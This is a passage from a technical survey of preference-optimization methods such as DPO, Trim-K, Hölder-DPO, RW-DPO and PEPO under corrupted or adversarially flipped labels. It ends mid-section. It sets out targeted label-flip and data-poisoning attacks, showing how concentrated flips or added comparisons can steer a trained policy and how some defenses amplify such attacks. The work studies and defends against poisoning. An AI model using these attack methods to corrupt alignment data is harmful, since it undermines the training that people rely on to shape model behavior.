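The direction agrees with the theory, and the difference grows with the privacy noise. The 4.2-point difference at ρ = 27% is only about 1.3 standard errors, but the 5.8-point difference at ρ = 38% is about 3.4.

Neither row tests an adversary, because the corruption step makes a randomly chosen tenth of the labels wrong, either before or after the privacy flips. When the flips come second, they correct some of the wrong labels. At ρ = 27%, 31.5% of the labels end up wrong if corruption comes first and 34.2% if it comes second. At ρ = 38%, the shares are 40.2% and 44.0%. The experiment therefore compares random flipping at slightly different rates. An adversary who concentrated the same number of flips on a few kinds of prompt could do much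 more damage.

The SquareχPO paper reports a similar test on the same data, with ε = 10% and ρ = 38%.

| Method | Corruption first | Privacy noise first |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| SquareχPO | 67.0% | 60.0% |

The paper gives spreads of 0.02 to 0.05 over five seeds. These are probably fractions, or 2 to 5 percentage points, so the advantage of the squared loss could be due to chance. The order of noise and corruption again mattered more than the choice of loss.

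## Does it help DPO to drop or down-weight suspect comparisons?

The bounds for DPO and rDPO contain a corruption term that more data cannot remove. Several methods try to reduce the effect of corruption by giving some comparisons less influence. They often help against random flips but have so far helped only a little against a targeted attack. Most of their theorems concern the learned parameters or the flipped labels and do not bound the lost reward.

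### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K for log-linear policies. It drops comparisons based on how much harm flipping their labels could do, regardless of how plausible the labels look. For comparison i, let v_i be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the loser, and let z_i be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(z_i))v_i. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of v_i and z_i, so the gradient becomes βσ(z_i)v_i. The two gradients differ by βv_i, the fixed shift that the flip attack described earlier exploits.

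The impact score s_i = β‖v_i‖ is the length of this shift. It is the same whichever response won, so the learner can compute it from attacked data before training. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is an assumed upper limit on the number of flips, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one at rank r ≤ K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). For K = 100 and τ = 50, the weights rise from 0.14 at rank 1 to 0.98 at rank 100.

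Trimming has a cost, because comparisons with a long v_i also tend to carry the most information about θ. Theorem 3.1 accounts for both effects. Let s_(j) be the j-th highest score among n comparisons. For any choice of at most K flips, the gradient of the trimmed, attacked loss differs from the gradient of the full, clean loss by at most

(K·s_(K+1) + s_(1) + … + s_(K))/n + K·s_(K+1)/(n − K).

The first term limits the bias from discarding clean data, and the second limits the effect of flips that survive trimming. Soft-Trim-K has a similar bound.

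This bound is never better than the corresponding one for plain DPO. Without trimming, K flips shift the average gradient by at most (s_(1) + … + s_(K))/n, which is already part of the first term. Suppose n = 1,000 and K = 10, with ten scores of 1.5 and all others 0.5. The bound is 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.025 for Trim-K, because trimming reduces the largest possible effect of the flips from 0.015 to 0.005 but can introduce as much as 0.020 of bias. The actual bias may be much smaller, since it is zero when the removed comparisons have the same average gradient as the rest, but the learner can't compute it without the clean labels.

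Theorem 3.2 uses the gradient error Δ to bound how far an attack can move the parameters. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss and η the step size. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between the attacked run and the clean run by at most 1 − ημ, then adds at most ηΔ. The distance therefore never exceeds Δ/μ, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most Δ²/(2μ²). The theorem assumes that both runs stay within some distance D of the starting policy's parameters θ₀, because the logistic function flattens far from zero and μ would otherwise shrink toward zero.

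Since μ can be tiny, Yang and colleagues also add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². This raises the curvature to μ + λ but pulls the result away from clean DPO, and the bound becomes (Δ + λD)/(μ + λ). Because this is a weighted average of Δ/μ and D, the penalty improves the bound only when Δ/μ is larger than D, and it can never bring the bound below D. Any two sets of parameters in the allowed region are already at most 2D apart.

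### Distance from clean DPO and lost reward

These bounds compare a policy with DPO trained on clean labels. Clean DPO may favor responses that the data do not cover, so a policy can match it exactly and still lose a lot of reward. A policy can also move away from clean DPO and earn more. A small KL divergence between two policies limits how much they can differ in reward. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.018 allows a difference of at most 9.5% of the reward range. But a bound on the total loss would also have to include the loss of clean DPO itself.

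Trim-K is not the first DPO method with a guarantee against such adversaries, although Yang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to design DPO algorithms robust to them. Theorem 6.3 of the 2025 analysis by Zhou and colleagues bounds lost reward under strong contamination of labels, which includes targeted flips. Yang and colleagues mistakenly list that analysis among studies of random noise or distribution shift. Trim-K may still be the first modification of DPO designed specifically for targeted flips. Its bounds also hold for any fixed dataset, even if the clean labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

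### Trimming under three kinds of attack

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit posts. A small frozen language model supplied 384 features. For 22% of the comparisons the two responses had identical features, so flipping those labels had no effect.

The researchers flipped 48,000 labels (30%) either at random, on the comparisons with the highest impact scores, or with a targeted attack that steers DPO in the opposite direction from clean training. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. The table shows the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy, measured over 100 candidate responses for each of 5,000 held-out prompts. The first column shows the results without trimming (K = 0).

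| Method | No flips | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

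The reduction from 0.155 to 0.018 is large partly because the attack selects comparisons by the same score as the defense, so Trim-K removes every flipped label. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the clean data. An attacker who knew about the defense would flip other comparisons.

Trim-K removed only 42% of the targeted flips, and trimming alone did worse than plain DPO. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it by a further 9%, and adding Soft-Trim-K by 5%. In a control experiment with the same penalty, removing high-impact comparisons worked slightly better than removing random ones under the targeted attack, but slightly worse on clean data and under random flips.

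rDPO did best under random flips and worst under the targeted attack. The researchers set its assumed flip rate to 30%, which multiplies the gradient shift from every flip by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 2.5. This correction amplifies flips that an adversary has chosen.

When few labels are corrupt, the defenses can make DPO worse. Yang and colleagues ran smaller tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and measured the divergence over two responses per prompt. With 5% targeted flips on the Stanford data, the divergence was 0.015 for DPO and 0.030 for Trim-K with the penalty. With 20%, it was 0.076 and 0.038, respectively. The other two datasets showed the same reversal. Trim-K without the penalty never beat DPO in these tests, at any attack size.

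### Limiting the pull of surprising labels

Other methods use the policy's predictions to decide how much to trust a label. Let p be the probability the current policy assigns to the recorded label. In DPO, the gradient of the loss with respect to the implied reward difference has magnitude 1 − p, so the labels with the lowest p have the largest effect on that difference.

DPO-COV, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, borrows the penalized offsets of R3M, here called noise terms, which cap each label's pull at the penalty rate λ. The loss also contains two terms for other problems:

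- To reduce overoptimization, a pessimism term favors policies that keep giving high probability to responses from a baseline policy.
- To discourage long answers, a length term subtracts ω from the reward for every token. If ω = 0.01 and the preferred response is 50 tokens longer, length alone accounts for 0.5 of the implied reward advantage, so the policy has less reason to favor that response.

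Chen and colleagues prove that DPO-COV is equivalent to a version with a separate reward model. They also derive error rates on corrupted data, measured by reward minus the length penalty, that match the best known rates on clean data. As in the theory of R3M, the rates match only if the total noise becomes negligible relative to the size of the dataset, because a fixed corrupted fraction causes a loss that no method can avoid. The noise terms shift the probability of each label before the label is drawn, so this model does not describe an adversary who reacts to the labels people gave.

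Hölder-DPO makes the pull fall to zero as a label becomes less probable. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, train with the loss

−(1 + t)pᵗ + t·p^(1+t), with t = 2 as the default.

At t = 1, this loss is the squared loss of SquareχPO, up to a constant. At t = 2, the losses at p and 1 − p always sum to −1, so random flips at rate ρ only multiply the expected loss by 1 − 2ρ and shift it by a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ.

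The disadvantage is that the default loss does not recover win rates. If a response wins 60% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the policy predicts 100%, so the policy learns which response people prefer but overestimates how strongly they prefer it.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, with their method, the effect of a very small share of flipped labels on the learned parameters vanishes as the policy becomes certain that those labels are wrong. Under DPO, the effect approaches a positive constant. The result does not bound the effect of 10% corruption, and it gives little protection for nearly even comparisons.

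The paper's estimate of how many labels are wrong also assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This assumption fails in the earlier example where B beats A 55% of the time, because reversing a win for B produces a label that still has a probability of 45%. Even if no labels are flipped, the formula returns a flip rate of 13% when a policy gives half of them a probability of 90% and the other half 50%. The paper's estimate that about 25% of Anthropic's helpful–harmless labels are wrong may therefore include honest disagreement.

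### Estimating the reliability of annotators and labels

If the dataset records who gave each label, a method can also learn how reliable each annotator is. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotator's reliability, u, as the probability that a label from that person is correct. Training alternates between three updates.

1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, w = up/(up + (1 − u)(1 − p)).
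2. Update the policy with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse.
3. Move each annotator's u toward the average w of that person's labels.

For a label with p = 10%, w is 50% if the annotator's reliability u is 90%, and 14% if u is 60%. The label's pull is w − p, which is positive whenever u is above one half. RE-PO can therefore remove almost all of a suspicious label's influence, but it reverses the label only if the annotator is wrong more often than right. With a single annotator, RE-PO uses the same likelihood as FA-DPO with one learned flip rate.

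The convergence theorem shows that, with unlimited data, the estimates of u converge to the true reliabilities if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct and are not all 50%. It does not show that training produces such a policy. The model also assumes that each annotator makes errors at the same rate on every comparison. An attacker can exploit this by lying about one topic and answering honestly elsewhere. If 5% of an annotator's labels are lies, u would be about 95%, and a lie with p = 10% would still get w = 68%.

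Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) estimates a separate weight for every label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, define the weight as the probability that the label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 means full trust, a weight of one half gives the label no effect, and a weight of 0 makes training use the opposite label. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, and only labels that the policy contradicts beyond a cutoff lose weight. The penalty stops growing for very small weights, so a label can be completely reversed.

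The paper's first theorem limits what any such method can achieve. Suppose the learner knows the true rewards and that flipped and honest labels are equally common. If the rewards of two responses differ by d, even the best possible guess about whether a single label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 4.7% at d = 3. Finding every flip among n comparisons takes reward differences of about log n. For 20,000 comparisons this is 9.9, a difference at which the better response wins 99.995% of the time. Most real preferences are much less one-sided, so some honest labels can't be told apart from flips.

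Under stronger assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction of θ⋆ in a linear model and finds most of the clear-cut flips, even when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped and the flips depend on the features. However, reward differences must grow faster than log n, and the initial DPO fit must already point in nearly the right direction, which a targeted attack is designed to prevent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover the settings the paper uses for language models.

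The table compares how much influence one label has under each loss. The losses differ in overall scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The RW-DPO row uses the paper's language-model cutoff after one update and implied reward differences with a typical spread of 1.

| Method | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| DPO-COV, λ = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
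| Hölder-DPO, t = 2 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| RE-PO, u = 80% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| RW-DPO | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

### Distributional robustness

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for a change in the population, such as new users with different tastes. It trains the model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the data, which gives more weight to comparisons that the model fits badly. If those comparisons have flipped labels, the extra weight increases the harm to the model.

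*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO). The method optimizes for the nearby distribution under which the labels fit best, whereas distributionally robust methods normally use the one under which they fit worst. The loss is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of p^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, training maximizes the average p, and a label with p = 10% gets one ninth the weight of one with p = 90%. Because p and 1 − p add up to 1, this loss also tolerates random flips at an unknown rate, like the default loss of Hölder-DPO.

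Wu and colleagues present a theorem that uses the Dr. DPO loss as an upper bound on the loss under other distributions near the data. This bound can hold for the most favorable of those distributions but not for all of them. In the paper's example with two comparisons, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17, while the ordinary average loss on the observed data is 0.55. The method therefore offers no protection against a harmful shift in the population, and the theorem does not cover an adversary who chooses which labels to flip.

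Yang and colleagues also tested two methods that do optimize for the worst nearby distribution, WDPO and KLDPO. Their divergence from clean DPO stayed between 0.09 and 0.11 in every test, including the one without flipped labels. Under the targeted attack they scored 0.103 and 0.107, slightly better than Trim-K with the penalty. This stability is weak evidence of robust learning, because a policy that didn't depend on the labels would also have a stable score across tests.

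### Results with language models

The main language-model experiments with these methods use random flips or the noise already in the data, so they do not test a targeted attack.

Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO both did better than DPO when 40% of the preference labels were flipped at random. On the helpful–harmless data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for rDPO and 55.2% for DPO. On multilingual dialogues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 58.0% for DPO.

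Cao and colleagues added no flips in their main tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. The gain depended heavily on tuning, and the win rate was only about 31% when training started from a reliability of 75% or 99% instead of 90%. On a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO gained 3.0 points with Mistral-7B and 4.4 points with Llama-3-8B.

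Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons. They then used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels.

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO detected only about 30% of the flips and flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. With no flips, it won 52.8% of comparisons against clean DPO, so correcting flipped labels cannot explain the whole improvement. Reducing the weight of difficult comparisons may help even when their labels are correct.

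### When the flipped labels become the majority

Giving more weight to labels that the policy already predicts well can make a concentrated attack worse. In the earlier example, an adversary cuts B's win rate against A from 55% to 45%. DPO with a flexible enough policy fits the 45% and slightly favors A. RW-DPO would probably do the same, because a policy that predicts 45% does not strongly contradict any of these labels. The default losses of Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO are lowest when the policy puts B's win rate at 0%, so minimizing them makes the policy nearly certain that A wins.

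The targeted attack on the Stanford data had a similar effect. Dr. DPO ended with a divergence of 1.066 from clean DPO, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the policy fits the attacked labels, the clean comparisons that contradict them become harder to fit, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

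## Is it safer to learn a reward first or to optimize the policy directly?

Neither approach is safer in general. When an adversary changes only labels and the models are linear, reward learning and DPO solve the same estimation problem and make the same errors. Their guarantees differ because only some methods are pessimistic about poorly covered responses, and either approach can include pessimism.

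### The same data give the same policy

A learner can fit a linear reward ŵᵀφ(s, a) by logistic regression and then maximize that reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The resulting policy is proportional to π₀(a | s)exp(ŵᵀφ(s, a)/β). DPO with log-linear policies runs the same regression with β(θ − θ₀) as the unknown vector, so it returns the parameters θ₀ + ŵ/β, which describe the same policy. The two methods agree on every dataset, clean or corrupted, if they use the same features, β and limits on the parameters.

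In the earlier example where an adversary raised C's estimated reward from 0 to 0.85, DPO with β = 0.1 picked C 40% of the time. The two-step learner also picks C 40% of the time, so its separate reward model gives no protection.

If a reward model's outputs span a range of at most R, the two-step policy stays within a KL divergence of R/β from the starting policy. DPO lacks this guarantee because its implied rewards can be unbounded for responses that nobody compared. This is why Song and colleagues could prove that DPO needs broader data coverage than RLHF that samples fresh responses.

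Zhou and colleagues conclude from their joint analysis that coverage is the only important difference between the two routes. Their reward learner needs single-policy coverage because it is pessimistic, while plain DPO lacks that pessimism and so needs all-policy coverage. If the reward learner instead maximizes the estimated reward without pessimism, their guarantee requires uniform coverage.

### Pessimism without a reward model

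If pessimism is what matters, a direct method that includes it should also need only single-policy coverage. This holds for SquareχPO, from the second paper by Zhou and colleagues, because of its χ² penalty.

However, the guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the starting policy, which is false for many datasets. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption with a method called PEPO.

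1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets and train a DPO-style policy on each. A small shift in the loss makes any given win rate imply a smaller reward advantage.
2. Read off the rewards that each policy implies, and give every response its lowest estimate.
3. Generate responses from the policy that is best for these lowest estimates under the usual KL charge.

Suppose three policies imply rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 for B, which people compared often, and −0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 for C, which they compared rarely. PEPO uses the disagreement between the policies in place of a confidence set. It favors B because B's lowest estimate is 0.45 and C's is −0.3, even though C has the higher average, 0.57.

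Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage when there are finitely many prompts and responses and the model treats each prompt-response pair separately. The theorem requires about 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) policies for |X| prompts and |A| responses, which is 67 for 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and δ = 5%. Their main experiments worked well with two or three policies. Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback with PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% with χPO. For Mistral-7B, the win rates were 87.2% and 82.8%. Standard errors were at most 1.6 percentage points.

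These results concern clean data, and PEPO's form of pessimism would not stop a concentrated attack. If an adversary reverses a fifth of the labels on C in a very large dataset, a random split gives every subset about the same share of reversed labels. The estimates of C's reward from all the policies are then near 0.85, so taking the lowest one doesn't help. Pessimistic reward learning also fails if its confidence set allows only for sampling noise, because the set shrinks as the dataset grows. It protects against the attack only when the learner adds a term for ε. The χ² penalty still helps because it depends on how rare a response is under the starting policy, which the adversary cannot change.

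### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "strong" and "Huber" refer to the two contamination models. The data column gives either the rate at which sampling error shrinks or the smallest dataset the theorem allows. The table omits factors for dimension and the number of steps.

| Guarantee | What may be altered | Model | Coverage | Corruption term | Data | Reward range | Must ε be known? | Main computing cost |
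|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward first** | | | | | | | | |
| Mandal and colleagues, Proposition 3.5 | Labels and features, strong | Linear MDP | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | At least 1/ε² | e^(2L) | Yes | Repeated fits, one planner call |
| Mandal and colleagues, Proposition 4.5 | Labels and features, strong | Linear MDP | κ | ε^(1/4) | At least 1/ε³ | 1/γ | Yes | About 1/ε³ planner calls |
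| Mandal and colleagues, Proposition 5.4 | Labels and features, strong | Linear MDP | κ and ν | √ε | At least 1/ε² | 1/γ | Yes | About 1/(εν) planner calls |
| Zhou and colleagues, Theorem 6.2 | Labels, strong | Linear bandit | Uniform | ε | 1/√n | 1/γ | No | One convex fit |
| Zhou and colleagues, Theorem 6.1 | Labels, strong | Linear bandit | Single-policy, κ | √ε | 1/√n | 1/γ | Yes | One convex fit, then a pessimistic search |
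| **Direct** | | | | | | | | |
| rDPO | Labels, random flips | Log-linear | All-policy | None | 1/√n | 1/γ | Flip rate only | One convex fit |
| DPO, Theorem 6.3 | Labels, strong | Log-linear | All-policy | √ε | 1/√n | 1/γ | No | One convex fit |
| SquareχPO, analysis by Weng and colleagues | Labels, Huber | Any finite policy class | Single-policy | ε | 1/√n | e^(2R) | Only to choose β | One non-convex fit |
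| Iterative SquareχPO | Labels, Huber | General preferences | Unilateral | √ε | 1/√n | None | Only for tuning | A preference fit, then self-play |
| PEPO | Nothing | Finite table | Single-policy | Not covered | 1/√n | e^(R/2) | Does not apply | L fits, slower generation |

The fairest comparison between the two routes is between Theorems 6.1 and 6.3, which cover the same adversary and have terms of the same form for corruption, sampling error and curvature. The main difference is single-policy versus all-policy coverage. The comparison policies also differ, since Theorem 6.1 holds against any policy, whereas Theorem 6.3 holds against π⋆, which the KL penalty keeps near the starting policy. If the best policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, the expected reward of π⋆ can be lower than the best policy's by up to β log 100, or 0.46 at β = 0.1.

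In the table, SquareχPO has a corruption term of ε and pessimistic reward learning has √ε, but this doesn't show that SquareχPO tolerates corruption better. Its guarantee assumes a weaker adversary, because Huber contamination cannot concentrate on one pair. The coverage measures also differ. SquareχPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, which can differ by a factor of thousands for long texts, while κ can stay small when those texts share features. This favors linear reward learning, but only if the reward is linear in the features.

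The ε^(1/4) in Proposition 4.5 comes from planning over several steps while an adversary alters whole records. No direct method in the table addresses that problem, so the ε^(1/4) doesn't mean that reward learning is worse than DPO. PEPO's row shows only what pessimism achieves on clean data, and iterative SquareχPO bounds a duality gap, not a loss of reward.

### Clean data and the choice of features

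*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on clean data, without using pessimism in either. Ignoring coverage factors, its error bounds are of order √(d_R/n) for reward learning and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Both bounds also include a term for the reward lost by staying near the starting policy.

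With ten features of each kind and β = 0.1, reward learning and DPO have equal errors at 1,000 comparisons. At 100 comparisons, the error is 0.32 for reward learning and 1 for DPO. At 100,000, it is 0.01 for reward learning and 0.001 for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that reward learning does better on small datasets and DPO on large ones.

Learning a reward first and optimizing the policy directly with DPO return the same policy when both use the same features and β, so neither is safer in that case. DPO's faster rate comes from the KL penalty. Suboptimality on the regularized objective equals β times a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the parameter error. A reward learner with the same penalty also gets this rate.

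The faster rate also disappears when one measures the loss against the best policy. If that policy has a KL divergence of 3 from the starting policy, staying close to the starting policy can add 0.3 to the loss at β = 0.1, far more than the estimation error of 0.001. Lowering β reduces this added loss but raises the estimation error. With the best β, the total loss is of order √(d_P/n), as Nika and colleagues also find.

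The remaining difference between the two approaches is the number of features each needs. If the reward depends on 10 features and the policy needs 100, tuned DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons as reward learning does. Such a gap is most likely in problems with several steps. In a maze, one number may describe the reward for reaching the exit, but a policy has to encode a direction for every location. Nika and colleagues therefore extend DPO to multi-step problems, but only those where each action has a predictable result.

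They also find that DPO has an advantage when the true reward isn't linear. If the best linear reward is wrong by at most m, reward learning can lose an extra 2m no matter how much data it has. For DPO, they bound the extra loss by the smaller of 2m and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and π⋆. They argue that the second quantity vanishes as β falls if the divergence stays bounded.

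But the divergence can grow as fast as 1/β. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has one response with feature 1 and another with feature 0. For the first prompt, the response with feature 1 has reward 1 and the response with feature 0 has reward 0. For the second prompt, the rewards are swapped. A log-linear policy with this single feature must treat the prompts alike, so its average reward is 0.5, while the best policy's is 1. As β falls, β times the divergence approaches 0.5. DPO avoids the error only if its policy features can express what the reward features cannot.

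### How many added comparisons can impose a policy?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset to bring the learned policy close to a chosen target. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of added comparisons needed against DPO and an upper bound on the number needed against reward learning. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows as the target moves away from the starting policy, so DPO becomes relatively harder to steer.

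The bounds show this only under extreme conditions. Let D be the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the starting policy, and let λ be the weight of the penalty on parameter length that both methods use. If we ignore the attacker's tolerance, the lower bound for DPO is positive only if λD² exceeds about 0.28 times the number of existing comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and λ = 1, D must exceed 53. At that distance, the log-odds between two responses can change by 53 if their feature vectors are a distance of 1 apart.

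Judging by these numbers, the condition seems restrictive in practice, though Nika and colleagues write that it is not. Even at D = 53, the theorem doesn't show that DPO is harder to attack, because that requires the lower bound for DPO to exceed the upper bound for reward learning. If both methods use the same features and β = 0.1, this happens only when D is above about 2,000.

An attacker who writes the whole dataset needs at least 1/β² times as many comparisons to steer DPO as to steer the reward learner, or 100 times as many at β = 0.1, but this difference comes from the penalty. DPO penalizes the length of θ − θ₀, while the reward learner penalizes the length of the reward parameters, which equal β(θ − θ₀). The same λ is therefore 1/β² times stronger in DPO. Multiplying the reward learner's λ by this factor makes the two methods again return the same policy on every dataset, so they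 are equally hard to steer. A stronger penalty also makes a method slower to learn from honest labels.

### Altered responses and problems with several steps

The strongest argument for learning a reward first is that Mandal and colleagues have theorems that cover an adversary who rewrites trajectories as well as labels, in problems where actions have uncertain results. Once a reward has been learned, a robust planner can find which actions lead to good states. Some of the proofs need repairs to their details, but no direct method has a comparable theorem. Pessimistic reward learning also measures coverage from the recorded features, so unlike SquareχPO, it can be used without knowing which policy produced the responses.

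Direct methods have the advantage in single-step problems, which include most language-model training. DPO needs only one fit and doesn't require a value of ε, and SquareχPO covers general policy classes. A learner that fits a reward first could be just as general. With the same squared loss, the same χ² penalty and matching model classes, it would get the same policy, but it would need a second optimization.

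None of the direct methods in the table has a published guarantee against altered prompts or responses. Zhou and colleagues limit their SquareχPO analysis to corrupted labels and contrast it on this point with Mandal and colleagues' work. But existing results seem to imply such a guarantee for single-step problems.

The earlier argument from SquareχPO's bounded loss also covers records with rewritten responses and gives a loss of order √ε. The χ² penalty helps here too, because an adversary who inserts comparisons that C wins can make C look well covered in the data but cannot change C's probability under the starting policy.

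The earlier regression bound for altered features of limited length also applies to plain DPO. It gives a loss of order ε under uniform coverage, provided ξ is well above 2ε.

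## Do the guarantees extend to several agents, many features and nonlinear models?

The multi-step guarantees above assume a single agent, far fewer features than records, and rewards and transitions that are linear in the features. Researchers have relaxed each assumption separately. The published rates for several agents match those for one agent, although some of the proofs have a gap. The results for many features and for nonlinear models apply to datasets that record rewards, not preferences.

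### Several agents with separate preferences

Nika and colleagues (2026) study k agents who act at the same time in a shared environment. The next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions through linear functions of known features. Each record contains two trajectories and one label per agent. Each agent's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with that agent's reward. An adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the records.

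The agents may want different things, so the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by switching alone. If V_i is agent i's expected reward, the Nash gap of a joint policy π is

Gap(π) = Σ_i [max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π)],

where π_−i is what the other agents do. If one agent could gain 0.3 by switching and another 0.1, the gap is 0.4. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

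Under uniform coverage, the method estimates each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. For every joint policy, it then computes a low estimate of what each agent gets and a high estimate of what that agent could get by switching policies. It sums the differences into an estimated gap and returns the joint policy with the smallest one. The estimated gap is at least as large as the true gap, up to a small error, and is small at a true equilibrium. The policy with the smallest estimated gap therefore has a small true gap.

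With enough data, the bound is

Gap ≤ C · kHε · (exp(H + √log(k/(2δε)))/ξ_R + H√d/ξ_P).

Here ξ_R and ξ_P are the uniform-coverage constants for rewards and transitions. The rate is kε^(1−o(1)), and the factor k is to be expected because the gap is a sum over agents. The reward term comes from Mandal and colleagues, so the doubt about its exponent applies here too.

### Covering one-agent deviations

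Uniform coverage is especially hard to achieve with several agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and the data must cover all of them if each joint action has its own feature.

However, covering only the equilibrium is not enough. If two agents always play (A, A) in the data, we can't tell whether either would gain by switching to B. The data must also cover (B, A) and (A, B), but it doesn't need to cover (B, B). This condition is called unilateral coverage, and iterative SquareχPO also needs a form of it. With five agents, ten actions each and one equilibrium action per agent, the data must cover 46 joint actions. Nika and colleagues express unilateral coverage through constants C_R for rewards and C_P for transitions, whose inverses play the role of κ.

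The method for this case has three steps.

1. Build a confidence set of rewards for each agent, using the likelihood as in the single-agent method.
2. Search the set for the rewards that make the equilibrium's gap largest.
3. Under those rewards, return the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, after adding a charge for joint actions that are rare in the data.

The learner doesn't know the equilibrium, so step 2 cannot compute the slope of the equilibrium's gap and instead uses a robust estimate of the average feature difference between the two behavior policies. This vector is the same for every agent and every reward, so it doesn't indicate which agent would want to deviate. But the guarantee seems to hold without the search. A lemma in the paper shows that the equilibrium has a gap of order √ε under every reward in the set, so any of those rewards is nearly as good as the worst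 one.

Theorem 4.1 gives a corruption term of order

k · H^(5/2)d^(3/4)√ε · (1/√C_R + 1/√C_P).

The statement omits a factor of 1/γ that appears in the proof.

A more serious problem is that the proof's first step applies the same lemma to the returned policy under the true rewards, but the lemma covers that policy only under the estimated rewards. If the step were valid, the rest of the proof would be unnecessary, because the equilibrium's true gap is zero. The proof misses joint actions such as (B, B) that are rare in the data and look good to both agents only because the estimates are wrong. The penalty in step 3 discourages this choice, but its size does not account for reward errors, which can be larger by a factor of 1/γ. The √ε rate is therefore plausible but not fully proved.

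### Settling for a weaker equilibrium

Both methods evaluate every joint policy, which is impossible in practice. With two agents, two actions each, ten states and five steps, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic joint policies, about 10³⁰.

Nika and colleagues avoid this search by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. An agent might still gain by deviating after seeing the signal, so the guarantee is weaker.

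Such an equilibrium is much easier to compute. Working backward from the last step, the agents repeatedly adjust their action probabilities toward whatever has worked well, using a method called Optimistic Hedge. The average of their play over T rounds approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound keeps its √ε term and gains a term of order Hk²/T, which more computation can make as small as desired. (The proof contains a step similar to the doubtful one above.)

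The paper calls the running time quasi-polynomial because it includes a term (kd)^(log(1/ε)). For two agents, 100 features and ε = 1%, this term is about 40 billion.

### Many features, few of which matter

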